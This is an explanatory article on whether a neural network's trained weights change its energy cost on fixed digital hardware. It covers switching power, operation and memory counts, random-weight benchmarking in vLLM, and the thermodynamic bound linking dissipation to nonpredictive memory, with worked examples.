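# Why a neural network's weights barely change its energy cost on fixed digital hardware

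## What it takes to run a neural network on a chip, and the claim about its weights

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. The weights are stored numbers, adjusted during training, that determine which function the network computes. Networks with the same structure can label photographs, continue a sentence or produce nonsense, depending on their weights. Most networks run on ordinary digital chips, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres, and running them takes a good deal of electricity. Whether the amount depends on what the weights encode is a question about both circuits and the physics of information.

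One way to test whether weights affect energy use is to run two networks of identical shape, one trained and one filled with random numbers, on the same chip with the same inputs, and compare the electricity they use. Programmers who measure speed already treat the two as equally fast. vLLM, a program for serving language models to users, has a "dummy" loading option that fills a model with random weights, mainly for profiling (finding out where the running time goes). It draws each weight from between −0.001 and 0.001, and vLLM's documentation recommends random values for "accurate performance measurements". This practice only concerns speed, though, and networks that run equally fast could still use different amounts of energy.

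### One layer, worked by hand

A network computes in layers, and most of the work in a layer is multiplying a matrix of weights by a list of numbers. Suppose a layer takes three numbers and outputs two. Its weights form a matrix with rows (2, −1, 0) and (1, 3, −2), and its inputs from the previous layer are 4, 1 and 5. The first output is 2×4 + (−1)×1 + 0×5 = 7, and the second is 1×4 + 3×1 + (−2)×5 = −3. The layer then usually applies a simple nonlinear rule. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so the next layer receives 7 and 0. The intermediate numbers that a network computes from an input are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed during inference, which means running a trained network on an input.

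The architecture is the arrangement and sizes of the layers (here, three numbers in and two out), and designers fix it before training. Precision is the number format for weights and activations, such as 16-bit floating point or 8-bit integer. Engineers commonly measure arithmetic in FLOPs, each of which is one floating-point addition or multiplication. A multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum, so it counts as two FLOPs. The layer above needs six multiply-adds, or 12 FLOPs. A layer whose weight matrix has m rows and n columns needs 2mn FLOPs.

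If the weights are changed to (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 2, 1), the outputs become 6 and 3, so the layer computes a different function. The chip still performs six multiply-adds in the same order, on numbers of the same width, with the same memory traffic. The formula 2mn depends on the size of the matrix, not on its weights. The chip even carries out the multiplication by zero, because an ordinary processor does not check for zeros before it multiplies, though some specialised hardware does.

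### Power, energy and flipping bits

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, or joules per second. Energy is the total number of joules used, which *Evaluation Metrics for DNNs Compression* (2023) describes as the area under the curve of power against time. Two jobs that draw the same power use different amounts of energy if one runs longer. In *MicroNets* (2020), Banbury, Zhou and colleagues measured 400 randomly generated image-classification networks on microcontrollers, the small, inexpensive processors inside household devices. The standard deviation of power across the networks was only 0.7% of the mean. Energy therefore rose with running time, which rose with the number of operations. The same network took longer on a smaller microcontroller but still used less energy, because the smaller chip drew less power.

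Two runs can also take the same time but draw different power. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse multiplied pairs of 2048-by-2048 matrices on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and changed only the numbers inside the matrices. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion FLOPs whatever the numbers are. For a given number format, the average running times were the same to the microsecond, yet power, and therefore energy, differed by up to 38%.

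The reason lies in how digital chips represent numbers. Nearly all of them use a technology called CMOS, in which a bit is a voltage on a tiny capacitance. A flip from 0 to 1 charges the capacitance and a flip from 1 to 0 discharges it. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V draws an energy CV² from the supply; half turns into heat on the way in, and the other half does so at the discharge. Multiplying by how often this happens, and adding what the chip draws when nothing happens, gives the standard law:

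P = αCV²f + P_static

Here P is the chip's power, C the total capacitance of its circuits, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency in cycles per second. The switching activity α is the fraction of the capacitance that the circuit charges, through flips from 0 to 1, in an average clock cycle. Static power, P_static, is the power a chip draws whether or not its circuits switch, because current leaks through transistors that are nominally off. Sources differ by a factor of two in the first term, but this doesn't affect the argument about weights. Course notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute count only flips from 0 to 1 and write the law as above, while *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021) puts ½ in front, which suits an α that counts flips in both directions.

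Of these quantities, only α depends directly on the numbers that the chip is processing. Manufacturing fixes C, and the operator or the chip's own power management sets V and f. *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and colleagues, 2022) notes that leakage does not depend on the circuit's activity. Circuit designers have long had to account for α. *Power Estimation Techniques for Integrated Circuits* treats the dependence of power on input patterns as the central problem of the field, because gates draw current almost only while they switch. The numbers can also affect the other terms indirectly, since a chip near its power or temperature limit lowers its clock frequency, which engineers call throttling, and a hotter chip leaks more. Gregersen and colleagues chose the largest power-of-two matrix size that did not regularly cause throttling.

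α depends on the bit patterns, and the number of bits that flip doesn't track how much a value changes. In four bits, going from 6 to 7 (0110 to 0111) flips one bit, while going from 7 to 8 (0111 to 1000) flips four. In the usual format for signed integers, going from 1 to −1 in eight bits flips seven. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues simulated a multiply-add unit with random signed integers as its operands (the weight and the activation). With operands of b bits and a running sum of B bits, they counted an average of 0.5b² + b flips in the multiplier and 0.5B + 2b in the part that keeps the sum. For a 32-bit sum, that makes 36 flips per multiply-add at 4-bit precision and 72 at 8-bit.

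Those formulas contain only bit widths because the simulation averaged over random numbers, so they do not strongly support the view that weights do not matter. A particular set of weights has its own count, and the average does not show how much that count can differ from it.

### The argument in four steps

The claim that a network's weights barely change its energy cost usually matters for what people want to infer from it. Laid out in full, the inference runs as follows:

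1. The architecture and the precision fix the operations that the chip performs.
2. Those operations fix nearly all the energy that the chip uses.
3. So networks of the same architecture and precision cost about the same to run, whatever functions they have learned.
4. So a thermodynamic bound on nonpredictive memory cannot favour the networks that predict well.

No publication seems to set out all four steps as one argument. The first two steps come from hardware engineering, and the bound comes from the physics of systems out of equilibrium.

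Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012) proved the bound in step 4 in *The thermodynamics of prediction*. Their theorem relates the work a system wastes when its input changes to its nonpredictive memory, which is the information its state holds about the present input that has no bearing on the next one. They conclude that a system that keeps a memory of its surroundings and runs at maximal energetic efficiency has to be predictive. According to step 4, predicting does not lower the energy use of a neural network on fixed digital hardware, though their conclusion might suggest that it would.

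Step 3 would be enough to establish step 4, because if every function takes the same energy to compute, energy use cannot single out the predictive ones. But step 4 can also hold without step 3. Swapping the two rows of weights in the small layer above swaps its two outputs. If we also swap the matching columns in the next layer, the network computes the same function as before. But the numbers now pass through the circuits in a different order, which may change α. Gregersen and colleagues found that sorting the entries of random matrices can lower power, and they propose rearranging the weights of real networks to save energy. They had not yet tried this on a trained network, and swapping whole rows allows much less freedom than sorting every entry. If it lowers power even slightly, two networks with identical predictions will use different amounts of energy.

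Even if a network's weights change its energy use, the change may not favour prediction. Let E(w) be the energy that a network with weights w uses, and L(w) its prediction error. Step 3 holds that E hardly varies with w. To overturn step 4, somebody would have to show both that E tends to fall as L falls and that nonpredictive memory is the reason. The second condition matters because training might, for instance, leave many activations at exactly zero, so that fewer bits flip. The trained network would then use less energy than the random one, but for a reason unrelated to the theorem.

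Step 4 is also limited to pressure that acts through the energy a network uses. It does not dispute that ordinary training pushes a language model's weights towards good prediction by reducing prediction error directly, with no energy term in the calculation. An engineer could even add a penalty on nonpredictive memory to the training objective, but this would use the theorem's formula without reflecting any saving of electricity. Still and colleagues also had in mind choosing the most efficient of many possible hardware implementations of a predictive algorithm. That is a choice between machines, whereas the argument about weights holds the machine fixed.

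A lower bound also has little effect on actual energy use unless the machine runs close to it. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019), which supports and generalises the result of Still and colleagues, distinguishes bounds that follow from information alone from losses specific to an implementation, such as resistance inside transistors. If the implementation losses are large enough, a chip uses well above the minimum energy for every possible set of weights, and the bound gives no reason to prefer one set over another.

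### Which evidence tests which step

Step 1 can be tested by inspecting programs and timing them. The equal running times on the A100 are good evidence that the chip did the same work each time, at least for a single matrix multiplication. Step 1 is less certain for systems whose weights determine how much computation they do, as when a language model's output determines the length of its answer.

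Measurements comparing energy across architectures support step 2 only if "operations" means more than a FLOP count. Lai (2018), in *Not All Ops Are Created Equal!*, found that energy varied by up to five times between types of neural-network operation on one microcontroller. Banbury and colleagues found that widening a layer from 138 to 140 channels added arithmetic but cut its running time from 37.5 to 21.5 milliseconds, because the software handles multiples of four much faster. Such quirks averaged out over whole networks of similar design, so their operation counts still predicted energy. On larger machines, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) traces unexpected energy use to the volume of computation, memory limits on how many inputs a GPU can process together, and slow central processors that leave the GPU idle, all of which can change while the weights stay the same.

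Precision belongs in step 1 as a condition, but its effect on energy varies. According to *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture* (2024), moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers lowers the energy of both arithmetic and memory access. *CARB* (2026) measured image-processing networks and found that changing the precision altered energy by a factor of only about 1.1, while changing the width of the layers altered it by a factor of 7.3 in one family of networks. According to the 2024 paper, the energy of an operation also depends on the sparsity of the data, meaning how many of the numbers are zero. Sparsity is a property of the values themselves, so step 2 cannot be strictly true.

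Testing step 3 requires experiments that vary only the numbers while holding shape and format constant. The A100 measurements do this, though with synthetic matrices instead of a trained network. The remaining evidence comes from circuit-level studies, many of them on systolic arrays, which are grids of multiply-add units through which data move in step. *Low-Power Data Streaming in Systolic Arrays* (2023) attributes the largest share of switching power to arithmetic, and treats that share as depending mainly on the size and format of the data and the complexity of the logic. Loading data uses less power, and the amount depends directly on how the incoming bits switch. *Layer-wise Weight Selection for Power-Efficient Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) instead simulates the switching of a multiply-add unit separately for each fixed weight value, which makes sense only if the weight also affects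 the power used by arithmetic. The two accounts are compatible, since "mainly" allows individual weights some effect, but the second is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of step 3.

Power readings can settle step 4 only when compared with a measure of prediction. A direct test would take many networks of one architecture and precision, rank them by prediction error and check whether energy falls along the ranking. Establishing where the bound applies and how large it is requires theory. In theory, energy use can also be independent of the weights for reasons unrelated to the number of operations. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) analyses an idealised analogue network that uses elastic elements instead of arithmetic. Its equilibrium free energy determines the work needed to change the input infinitely slowly. This free energy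 is the same for every input and every weight, so inference at that limit takes no energy, whatever the network has learned. At finite speed, the energy needed depends on how far the network's internal state moves between inputs, which depends on the weights.

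## Counting operations: where the energy of inference goes

Hardware engineers often estimate the energy of a computation by counting. They count what the chip has to do, multiply each count by a unit cost, and add what the chip draws simply by being on:

E = Σ(N × e) + Σ(D × d) + P_static × T

The first sum runs over the kinds of operation, such as 16-bit multiplication. For each kind, N is the number of operations the chip performs and e is the energy of one. The second sum runs over the connections inside the machine, such as the one between memory and processor. For each connection, D is the number of bits that cross it and d is the energy to move one bit. T is the running time.

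A dense network uses every weight to process every input. If the chip also runs the same instructions in the same order each time, the weights cannot change N or D. The layer sizes determine N, while D depends on the layer sizes, the precision and how the software spreads the work over the chip's memories. This is step 1 of the argument, and it fails only where the hardware skips zeros or the output has no fixed length.

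The weights can still affect the total energy through e and d, which are averages over whichever bits flip, and through T if the chip throttles. Step 2 is the claim that these effects are small. An estimate that uses one constant for e already assumes step 2, so it can't test that claim, but it does show what share of the total each of these effects could touch.

### A language model with 8 billion weights

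Language models usually produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In a dense model with 8 billion weights, each weight takes part in about one multiply-add (two FLOPs) per token, so a token takes about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOPs. Assuming each FLOP uses 1 picojoule (pJ, a trillionth of a joule), the arithmetic uses about 0.016 joules per token.

At 16 bits each, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, far more than a GPU can hold in its caches, the small fast memories next to its arithmetic units. So the GPU reads all the weights from DRAM, its main memory, for every token. Moving these roughly 1.3 × 10^11 bits uses about 0.64 joules at an assumed 5 pJ per bit, or 40 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

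The static term depends on how long the token takes. Nvidia's H200 GPU has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, according to vLLM's developers, so one pass through the weights takes at least 3.3 milliseconds. If the GPU draws 100 watts whether or not it is working (another assumption), that adds 0.33 joules. The arithmetic alone would take about 16 microseconds at the chip's rated speed. So when a GPU serves a single user, nearly all the energy goes into moving weights and powering the chip while it waits for them.

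### What an operation costs, in 2014 and now

The standard reference for unit costs is a table by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz. Horowitz (2014), in *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, gave rough figures for chips of the 45-nanometre generation, which was already several years old by then:

| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
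| Multiply two 32-bit integers | 3.1 |
| Add two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.4 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 64 bits from an 8-kilobyte cache | 10 |
| Read 64 bits from a 1-megabyte cache | 100 |
| Read 64 bits from DRAM | 1,300–2,600 |

Multiplying 32-bit integers takes about 15 times as much energy as multiplying 8-bit ones. This is close to the factor of 16 expected if the number of flips in a multiplier grows with the square of the bit width. Reading from DRAM takes far more energy, at least 350 times as much as a 32-bit floating-point multiplication.

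Even inside the processor, arithmetic used a small part of the energy. Horowitz put a complete addition instruction at around 70 pJ, mostly to fetch the instruction, read registers and control the circuits. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi (2025) presents this overhead as the reason Google built its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) around a systolic array of 256 by 256 units. The array reuses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per operation by more than a factor of ten.

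An ordinary processor spends most of its energy on handling instructions, whose bits are the same whatever the weights are. A systolic array removes much of that overhead, so the operands account for a larger share of the remaining energy. Any effect of the weights on energy use should therefore be easier to find on chips built for neural networks than on general-purpose ones.

More recent figures in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) support the assumed energy for memory access, with DRAM access at about 5 pJ per bit. The paper lists about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit floating-point operation, so the assumed 1 pJ seems six or seven times too high for the arithmetic circuits alone.

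For a whole chip, though, 1 pJ per FLOP is only slightly high. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts and about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second, or 0.7 pJ per FLOP if it reaches both limits at once. The newer B200, at 1,000 watts and about 2,250 trillion FLOPs per second, comes to 0.44 pJ. These figures include control, caches, leakage and whatever memory traffic the job causes. Energy per FLOP is still falling. Google reports from measurements in January 2026 that its Ironwood TPU causes 3.7 times less carbon per FLOP than the TPU v5p, although that measure also counts emissions from manufacturing.

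A similar check supports the memory figure. At 5 pJ per bit, an H200 reading at full speed would use about 190 watts for memory access, which is within its 700-watt power limit.

Arithmetic and memory access both take less energy now than in Horowitz's table, by similar factors. His figures imply 0.75 pJ per FLOP for a 16-bit multiply-add and 20 to 40 pJ per bit for DRAM, so moving a bit took 27 to 54 times as much energy as a FLOP. In the 2023 list, it takes about 33 times as much. At 0.15 pJ per FLOP, the arithmetic for the example token takes only 0.0024 joules, and reading the weights takes about 270 times as much.

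### Sharing the cost of reading weights

Companies that serve language models rarely answer one user at a time. The GPU handles a batch of requests together: it reads a block of weights once and applies it to the current token of every request. The arithmetic per token stays the same, but the requests share the cost of the read. With the original assumptions of 1 pJ per FLOP and 5 pJ per bit, and leaving out static power, the energy per token in millijoules is:

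| Requests in the batch | Reading weights | Arithmetic | Total | Arithmetic's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 16 | 656 | 2% |
| 8 | 80 | 16 | 96 | 17% |
| 40 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 50% |
| 256 | 2.5 | 16 | 18.5 | 86% |

The same saving occurs when a model reads a prompt, since it can process many tokens of the prompt in one pass.

Requests in a batch share each read of the weights, but the model stores intermediate results from earlier tokens separately for each request and reads them all back to produce the next token. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about 8 billion weights, these results take up about 131 kilobytes per earlier token at 16 bits. With 1,000 earlier tokens, reading them takes about 5 millijoules per new token. In a batch of 256, that is twice each token's share of the energy used to read the weights.

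Batch size also limits how much the weights' effect on arithmetic could change the total energy. If one set of weights lowered the energy of every multiply-add by a third, the total would fall by less than 1% for a single request, but by 29% in a batch of 256. Measuring power with one request could therefore miss an effect that is large in a busy data centre. The weights might also change the energy needed to read them, since d depends on bit patterns too, and that effect would be largest for a single request.

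Measurements inside a GPU agree with the direction of the table. In *CompPow*, Aga and Ibrahim (2026) separately measured the power drawn by three parts of AMD's MI300X, which were the compute chips, the chips that hold the largest cache and the memory interface, and the memory. They ran matrix multiplications with sizes taken mostly from Llama models with 70 and 405 billion weights. The compute chips drew the most power. The chips holding the cache and memory interface drew more power when the multiplications did less arithmetic per byte moved. The AMD researchers published only relative power, so their results can't confirm the table's values in joules.

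They also found that large matrix multiplications can push the GPU to its power limit, which makes it throttle. When the GPU is throttling, a change in energy per operation also changes T.

### Random weights as placeholders

vLLM's dummy weight option works as a speed test because the operation counts don't depend on the weights. vLLM's developers use it in a latency test on Llama 3 8B, with 5 warm-up rounds and 15 timed ones. The output text is gibberish, and vLLM's example script prints a notice of this above it.

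A network with random weights also doesn't end its answers at a sensible point, so benchmarks use a preset length. One of vLLM's benchmarks defaults to 128 tokens per request. This is reasonable for comparing two versions of the software, but it leaves out the trained model's effect on answer length.

Placeholder weights can mislead even at a fixed length, and vLLM's developers have changed their software because of this. An earlier version of vLLM drew all placeholder weights from the same narrow range around zero, which avoided invalid numbers in most models. The current version keeps that range for 16-bit weights but fills 8-bit floating-point weights with random values from the format's whole range. According to the documentation, real 8-bit weights use the whole range, and values from a narrow range "let power-capped GPUs run measurably faster than real weights do".

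A GPU draws less power for the same operations when the numbers it processes fall in a narrow range. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction. Numbers from a narrow range share a few exponents, so the exponent bits flip less often as one number follows another through the circuits. This lower switching activity reduces both power draw and throttling.

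vLLM's documentation gives no size for the effect. An extreme case comes from Schultheis, Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026), in *One Simple Trick for Improving the Performance of Energy-Limited Local Inference*. On an Nvidia L40S, a data-centre GPU, a sequence of matrix operations took 796 milliseconds with ordinary numbers and 631 with all zeros. No useful network consists of zeros, so real weights will differ from one another by much less than this.

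Placeholder weights therefore reproduce N and D exactly, but they may not reproduce e, d or, on a GPU at its power limit, T. This counts against a strict reading of step 3 but not against step 4, because the developers corrected the error without trained weights. They replaced one set of random numbers with another whose bits vary as much as those of real weights, and a network filled with either set can't make useful predictions.

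### Why a FLOP count predicts energy poorly

Many published estimates of a network's energy use count only FLOPs, which are just one term of the formula. Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this approach with the BUTTER-E dataset. They trained fully connected networks, in which every unit of a layer receives every output of the layer before, on a supercomputer at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The networks had from 32 to about 33 million weights, arranged in 2 to 20 layers and eight overall shapes, and were trained on 13 datasets. Each of the 41,129 runs had a computer to itself, with two CPUs and either no GPUs or two Nvidia V100s. A built-in meter recorded the entire machine's power draw every minute.

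Energy rose in proportion to the amount of training data, as a simple count would predict, but not in proportion to FLOPs or the number of weights. On the GPUs, the energy per training example hardly changed until a network had about a million weights, then grew roughly linearly. This change occurs near the capacity of the V100's 6-megabyte cache, which holds about 1.6 million 32-bit weights. A network too large for the cache has to fetch weights from main memory repeatedly.

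Tripp and colleagues then fitted a formula similar to the one at the start of this section, with terms for the energy per operation, the energy of reaching each level of memory and fixed overheads. It predicted the energy of GPU runs with an average error of 2.7% and CPU runs with an error of 20%. They conclude that the number of operations "plays only a minor role" on this hardware. The fit may not separate these terms reliably, because operations, weights and memory use all grow together as a network gets larger. The flat stretch below a million weights is stronger evidence because it is visible without any fitting.

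A larger network can even take less energy to train than a smaller one. Larger networks needed fewer passes through the data to reach a given prediction error, and the extra weights added little energy as long as they fitted in a cache. The most energy-efficient size for a given error was nearly always within a factor of two of the size at which the network's data overflowed a cache, and it was often far larger than the size that needed the fewest FLOPs.

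BUTTER-E measured training, which adds a backward pass and weight updates to the forward pass of inference, so its exact figures do not apply to inference. The dataset also provides little evidence about step 3. The fitted formula predicted GPU runs well without using the values of the weights, which changed throughout every run. But a GPU machine in the study drew at least 374 watts while idle, and many of the networks were too small to keep two GPUs busy, so a modest effect of the weights on the energy used for arithmetic could easily have gone undetected.

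The static term alone can produce large differences in energy use. Two types of CPU machine in the study differed only in memory and storage, yet one drew 168 watts more at idle. An hour of identical work therefore used about 605 kilojoules more on that machine. Tripp and colleagues had to correct for such differences before comparing runs.

Energy use can also change when the same network does the same arithmetic on the same machine in a different order. Schultheis and colleagues noticed this while training a language model on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI work. The model had half a billion weights and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Its last layer computes a score for every token with a very large matrix multiplication, which is followed by a slower step that mostly waits for memory. The chip hit its power or temperature limit during the multiplication and throttled,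 then cooled down during the next step while its arithmetic units were largely idle.

They split the batch of 64 text sequences into groups of 16 for this last part, so that short bursts of arithmetic alternated with short waits. This shortened the training run by 20%, from 20 minutes 45 seconds to 16 minutes 30 seconds. Average power rose from 165 to 178 watts, but the energy used at the wall socket fell by 14%, from 57 to 49 watt-hours. The split version moved slightly more data because it had to combine results from the separate groups, so going by counts of operations and bits, it should have used a little more energy.

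The saving depends on how close a machine runs to its limits. On the better-cooled L40S, the best split cut run time by 2.5% and energy by 1.3%. Inference with an 8-billion-weight Llama model in vLLM sped up by at most 1.6%, and only with very long inputs. Limiting the clock frequency can also save energy without reordering. When Aga and Ibrahim capped the frequency of the computing parts during data transfers between GPUs, the transfers used 10% less energy on average and ran 1.4% slower.

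Cache size and scheduling affect a trained network and a random one in the same way, because neither depends on the function the weights encode. The energy saved by scheduling does depend somewhat on the values in the matrices. With all-zero matrices, the L40S drew 267 watts instead of 345 and was less likely to throttle, so splitting the work saved only 0.3% of the energy.

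## The thermodynamic bound on nonpredictive memory

The theorem that Still and colleagues proved in 2012 connects energy with how well a system predicts, unlike an energy estimate that counts operations. The theorem applies to systems that respond to a changing environment while exchanging heat with their surroundings, such as a receptor molecule on a cell's surface. The natural unit of energy for such systems is k_B T, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature k_B T is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, far less than a chip uses per operation.

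### A system, a signal and a heat bath

The system has a state s, and its environment provides a signal x. For a receptor, s might be which of two shapes the molecule is in, and x might be whether a certain chemical is present. The system's energy E(s, x) depends on both. Time advances in pairs of steps. In the work step, the signal changes from x_t to x_{t+1} while the system stays in state s_t. The old state may suit the new signal less well, so the system's energy changes, and this change counts as work done on the system. In the relaxation step, the signal stays fixed while the system moves to a new state s_{t+1} and exchanges heat with its surroundings.

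Since the system responds to the signal, its state carries information about the signal. Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I[s; x] = H[s] − H[s|x]

H[s] is the entropy of s, which measures uncertainty about s, and H[s|x] is the uncertainty about s that remains after x is known. Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent. If the signal has two equally likely values and each always produces a different state, the mutual information is ln 2 nats (about 0.69), or one bit.

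The theorem uses two such quantities. The memory, I_mem = I[s_t; x_t], is the information the state holds about the present signal. The predictive information, I_pred = I[s_t; x_{t+1}], is the information it holds about the next signal. The nonpredictive memory, which Still and colleagues also call nostalgia, is I_mem − I_pred.

### Deriving the bound

Work done on a system is not necessarily wasted, because some of it may remain in the system as free energy, which is energy that could still do work. For a system away from equilibrium, the average free energy F obeys

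β⟨F⟩ = β⟨E(s, x)⟩ − H[s|x]

where β stands for 1/k_B T and the angle brackets average over all histories of the signal and the system. The dissipated work, W_diss, is the work done minus the rise in free energy.

In a work step, the work done is ⟨E(s_t, x_{t+1})⟩ − ⟨E(s_t, x_t)⟩. The same energy difference appears in the change in free energy, so it cancels and leaves only the entropies:

β⟨W_diss⟩ = H[s_t|x_{t+1}] − H[s_t|x_t]

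By the definition of mutual information, the first entropy is H[s_t] − I_pred and the second is H[s_t] − I_mem. Therefore

β⟨W_diss⟩ = I_mem − I_pred

For the work step alone this is an equality. Each nat of nonpredictive memory corresponds to exactly k_B T of dissipated work.

The relaxation steps add further waste. A relaxing system moves towards equilibrium, so on average its free energy falls or stays the same. Summing over a whole protocol, meaning the full sequence of signal changes, gives

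β⟨W_diss⟩ = Σ(I_mem − I_pred) + β × (free energy lost in relaxation)

Since the last term cannot be negative, the total nonpredictive memory is a lower bound on the total dissipation.

The bound also tightens Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Under this principle, erasing one bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Still and colleagues showed that the heat released over a protocol is at least k_B T times the sum of the erased information and the total nonpredictive memory. The erased information is the fall in H[s|x] from the start of the protocol to the end. A device that keeps a memory of its input can therefore approach Landauer's limit only if almost all of that memory is predictive. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that dissipation on the scale of Landauer's limit typically returns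 when a device runs in a closed cycle and has to reuse a limited memory. Otherwise, reversible computation with a supply of fresh, ordered resources could in principle avoid it.

The proof makes few demands on the signal, which can follow any random process. The system has to meet stricter conditions:

- Its next state depends only on its current state and the current signal, a property called Markovian dynamics.
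- It starts in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings and stays in contact with them.
- Its state has no influence on the signal. If it could steer the signal, a high I_pred might reflect control instead of prediction.

*Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) rederives the bound and stresses that it also relies on free energy falling whenever the system relaxes.

### A system with two states

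Suppose the signal has two values and flips at each step with probability 0.1. The system also has two states, one matching each value of the signal. A mismatch raises the system's energy by 4 k_B T, and the system relaxes fully at every step.

After relaxation, the chance of a mismatch is 1/(1 + e^4), or 1.8%. The signal then may flip, which raises the chance of a mismatch to 11.4%. The average work per step is 4 k_B T × (0.114 − 0.018), or about 0.39 k_B T. In the long run, the average free energy is the same after every full cycle, so all of this work ends up as heat.

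For the information, the system's memory is ln 2 minus the entropy of a 1.8% chance, which comes to 0.60 nats. Its predictive information is ln 2 minus the entropy of an 11.4% chance, or 0.34 nats. The nonpredictive memory is about 0.27 nats, so at least 0.27 of the 0.39 k_B T was unavoidable for a system with this memory. The same calculation for other flip probabilities gives:

| Chance that the signal flips | I_mem (nats) | I_pred (nats) | Nonpredictive memory (nats) | Average work (k_B T) |
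|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 3.47 |

With a flip probability of 0.5, the next signal is independent of the current one, so all of the system's memory is nonpredictive. Work rises to 1.93 k_B T, about three times the bound.

In the last row, the signal flips 90% of the time, which makes it as predictable as one that flips 10% of the time, since the best guess is the opposite value. The nonpredictive memory is the same in both cases, but the work is nine times as high. After most flips the system is in the high-energy state, and it holds free energy that a better-designed device could have recovered. This system relaxes and loses that energy as heat. So even in a toy model, two cases with equal nonpredictive memory can differ widely in energy use.

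Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, examined how close the bound comes to the true dissipation. They also studied a two-state system, but used very small time steps. If the environment changes at rate κ and the system relaxes at rate k, nonpredictive memory accounts for at least 1/(1 + κ/k) of the dissipation, which is half when the two rates are equal. When the system is much faster than its environment, nearly all the dissipation comes from nonpredictive memory, much as in the first row of the table. When the system is much slower and only weakly coupled to its environment, the share falls towards zero. They checked the lower limit of 1/(1 + κ/k) numerically across many two-state models and expect it to hold for larger systems, but did not prove that it does.

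### Remembering nothing

The link between efficiency and prediction only holds for systems that keep some memory, because a system with no memory has no nonpredictive memory either. In the two-state example with a flip probability of 0.1, lowering the energy penalty for a mismatch reduces dissipation but also makes the system a worse predictor. When the penalty falls from 4 to 1 k_B T, the system follows the signal more loosely. Its predictive information drops from 0.34 to 0.07 nats, and its work drops from 0.39 to 0.05 k_B T. With no penalty, the system does not respond to the signal and dissipates nothing.

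Still and colleagues avoid this outcome by noting that many biological functions need some correspondence between a system and its environment. Such a function, rather than the bound, requires the system to have some memory, and the most efficient memory of a given size is the most predictive one.

Susanne Still later made the zero-memory case explicit in *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations* (2017), which analysed information engines. These engines measure something and use the result to extract work. The classic example, by Leo Szilard, is a box with a single gas particle and a partition in the middle. An observer who knows which half holds the particle can let it push the partition towards the empty side, which yields up to k_B T ln 2 of work. Recording which half holds the particle takes at least as much work, so an engine running at a single temperature cannot produce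 net work.

If the observer instead records which third of the box holds the particle, the record requires at least k_B T ln 3, or 1.10 k_B T, of energy. The record doesn't help when the particle is in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the average yield is at most two thirds of k_B T ln 2, or 0.46 k_B T. The engine therefore loses at least 0.64 k_B T per cycle to irrelevant information. The minimum loss can be zero if the observer records the correct half or records nothing. Still writes that minimising dissipation at fixed temperature "does not force the observer to do anything".

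Memory starts to pay when the engine can record at a low temperature T and extract work at a higher one, T′. The net work is then at most

k_B T′ × (relevant information) − k_B T × (all recorded information)

Recording the correct half yields up to k_B(T′ − T) ln 2, while recording nothing yields nothing. The observer who records thirds can gain net energy only if T′ is more than about 2.4 times T. *Partially Observable Szilard Engines* (2021) finds the same trade-off when the observer can see only part of what matters. Choosing the record that maximises Still's limit is mathematically identical to the information bottleneck, an established machine-learning method for compressing data while keeping what is relevant. Prediction has a physical benefit here because the engine uses information to extract energy.

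### Machines that write, read and follow patterns

In *Thermodynamics of complexity and pattern manipulation*, Garner, Thompson and colleagues (2017) compared two types of machine that process a pattern, such as a tape of symbols, a few symbols at a time. Generators use work to write a pattern, and extractors gain work by erasing one. Both need enough memory to get the statistics of the coming symbols exactly right. The researchers found that the choice of memory doesn't affect the maximum work an extractor can gain, but a generator wastes the least work when its memory keeps only what it needs to predict those symbols.

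A generator writing a tape with the same statistics as the signal above, where each symbol differs from the last with probability 0.1, needs to remember only the last symbol. If it writes ten symbols at a time, it wastes at least 0.33 k_B T per batch. A generator that remembers the last ten symbols is no more accurate, but wastes at least 3.3 k_B T per batch. Garner and colleagues attribute the difference between generators and extractors to copying. A generator ends up with information about the past both on the tape and in its memory, whereas an extractor only moves information from the tape into its memory, which it can do reversibly.

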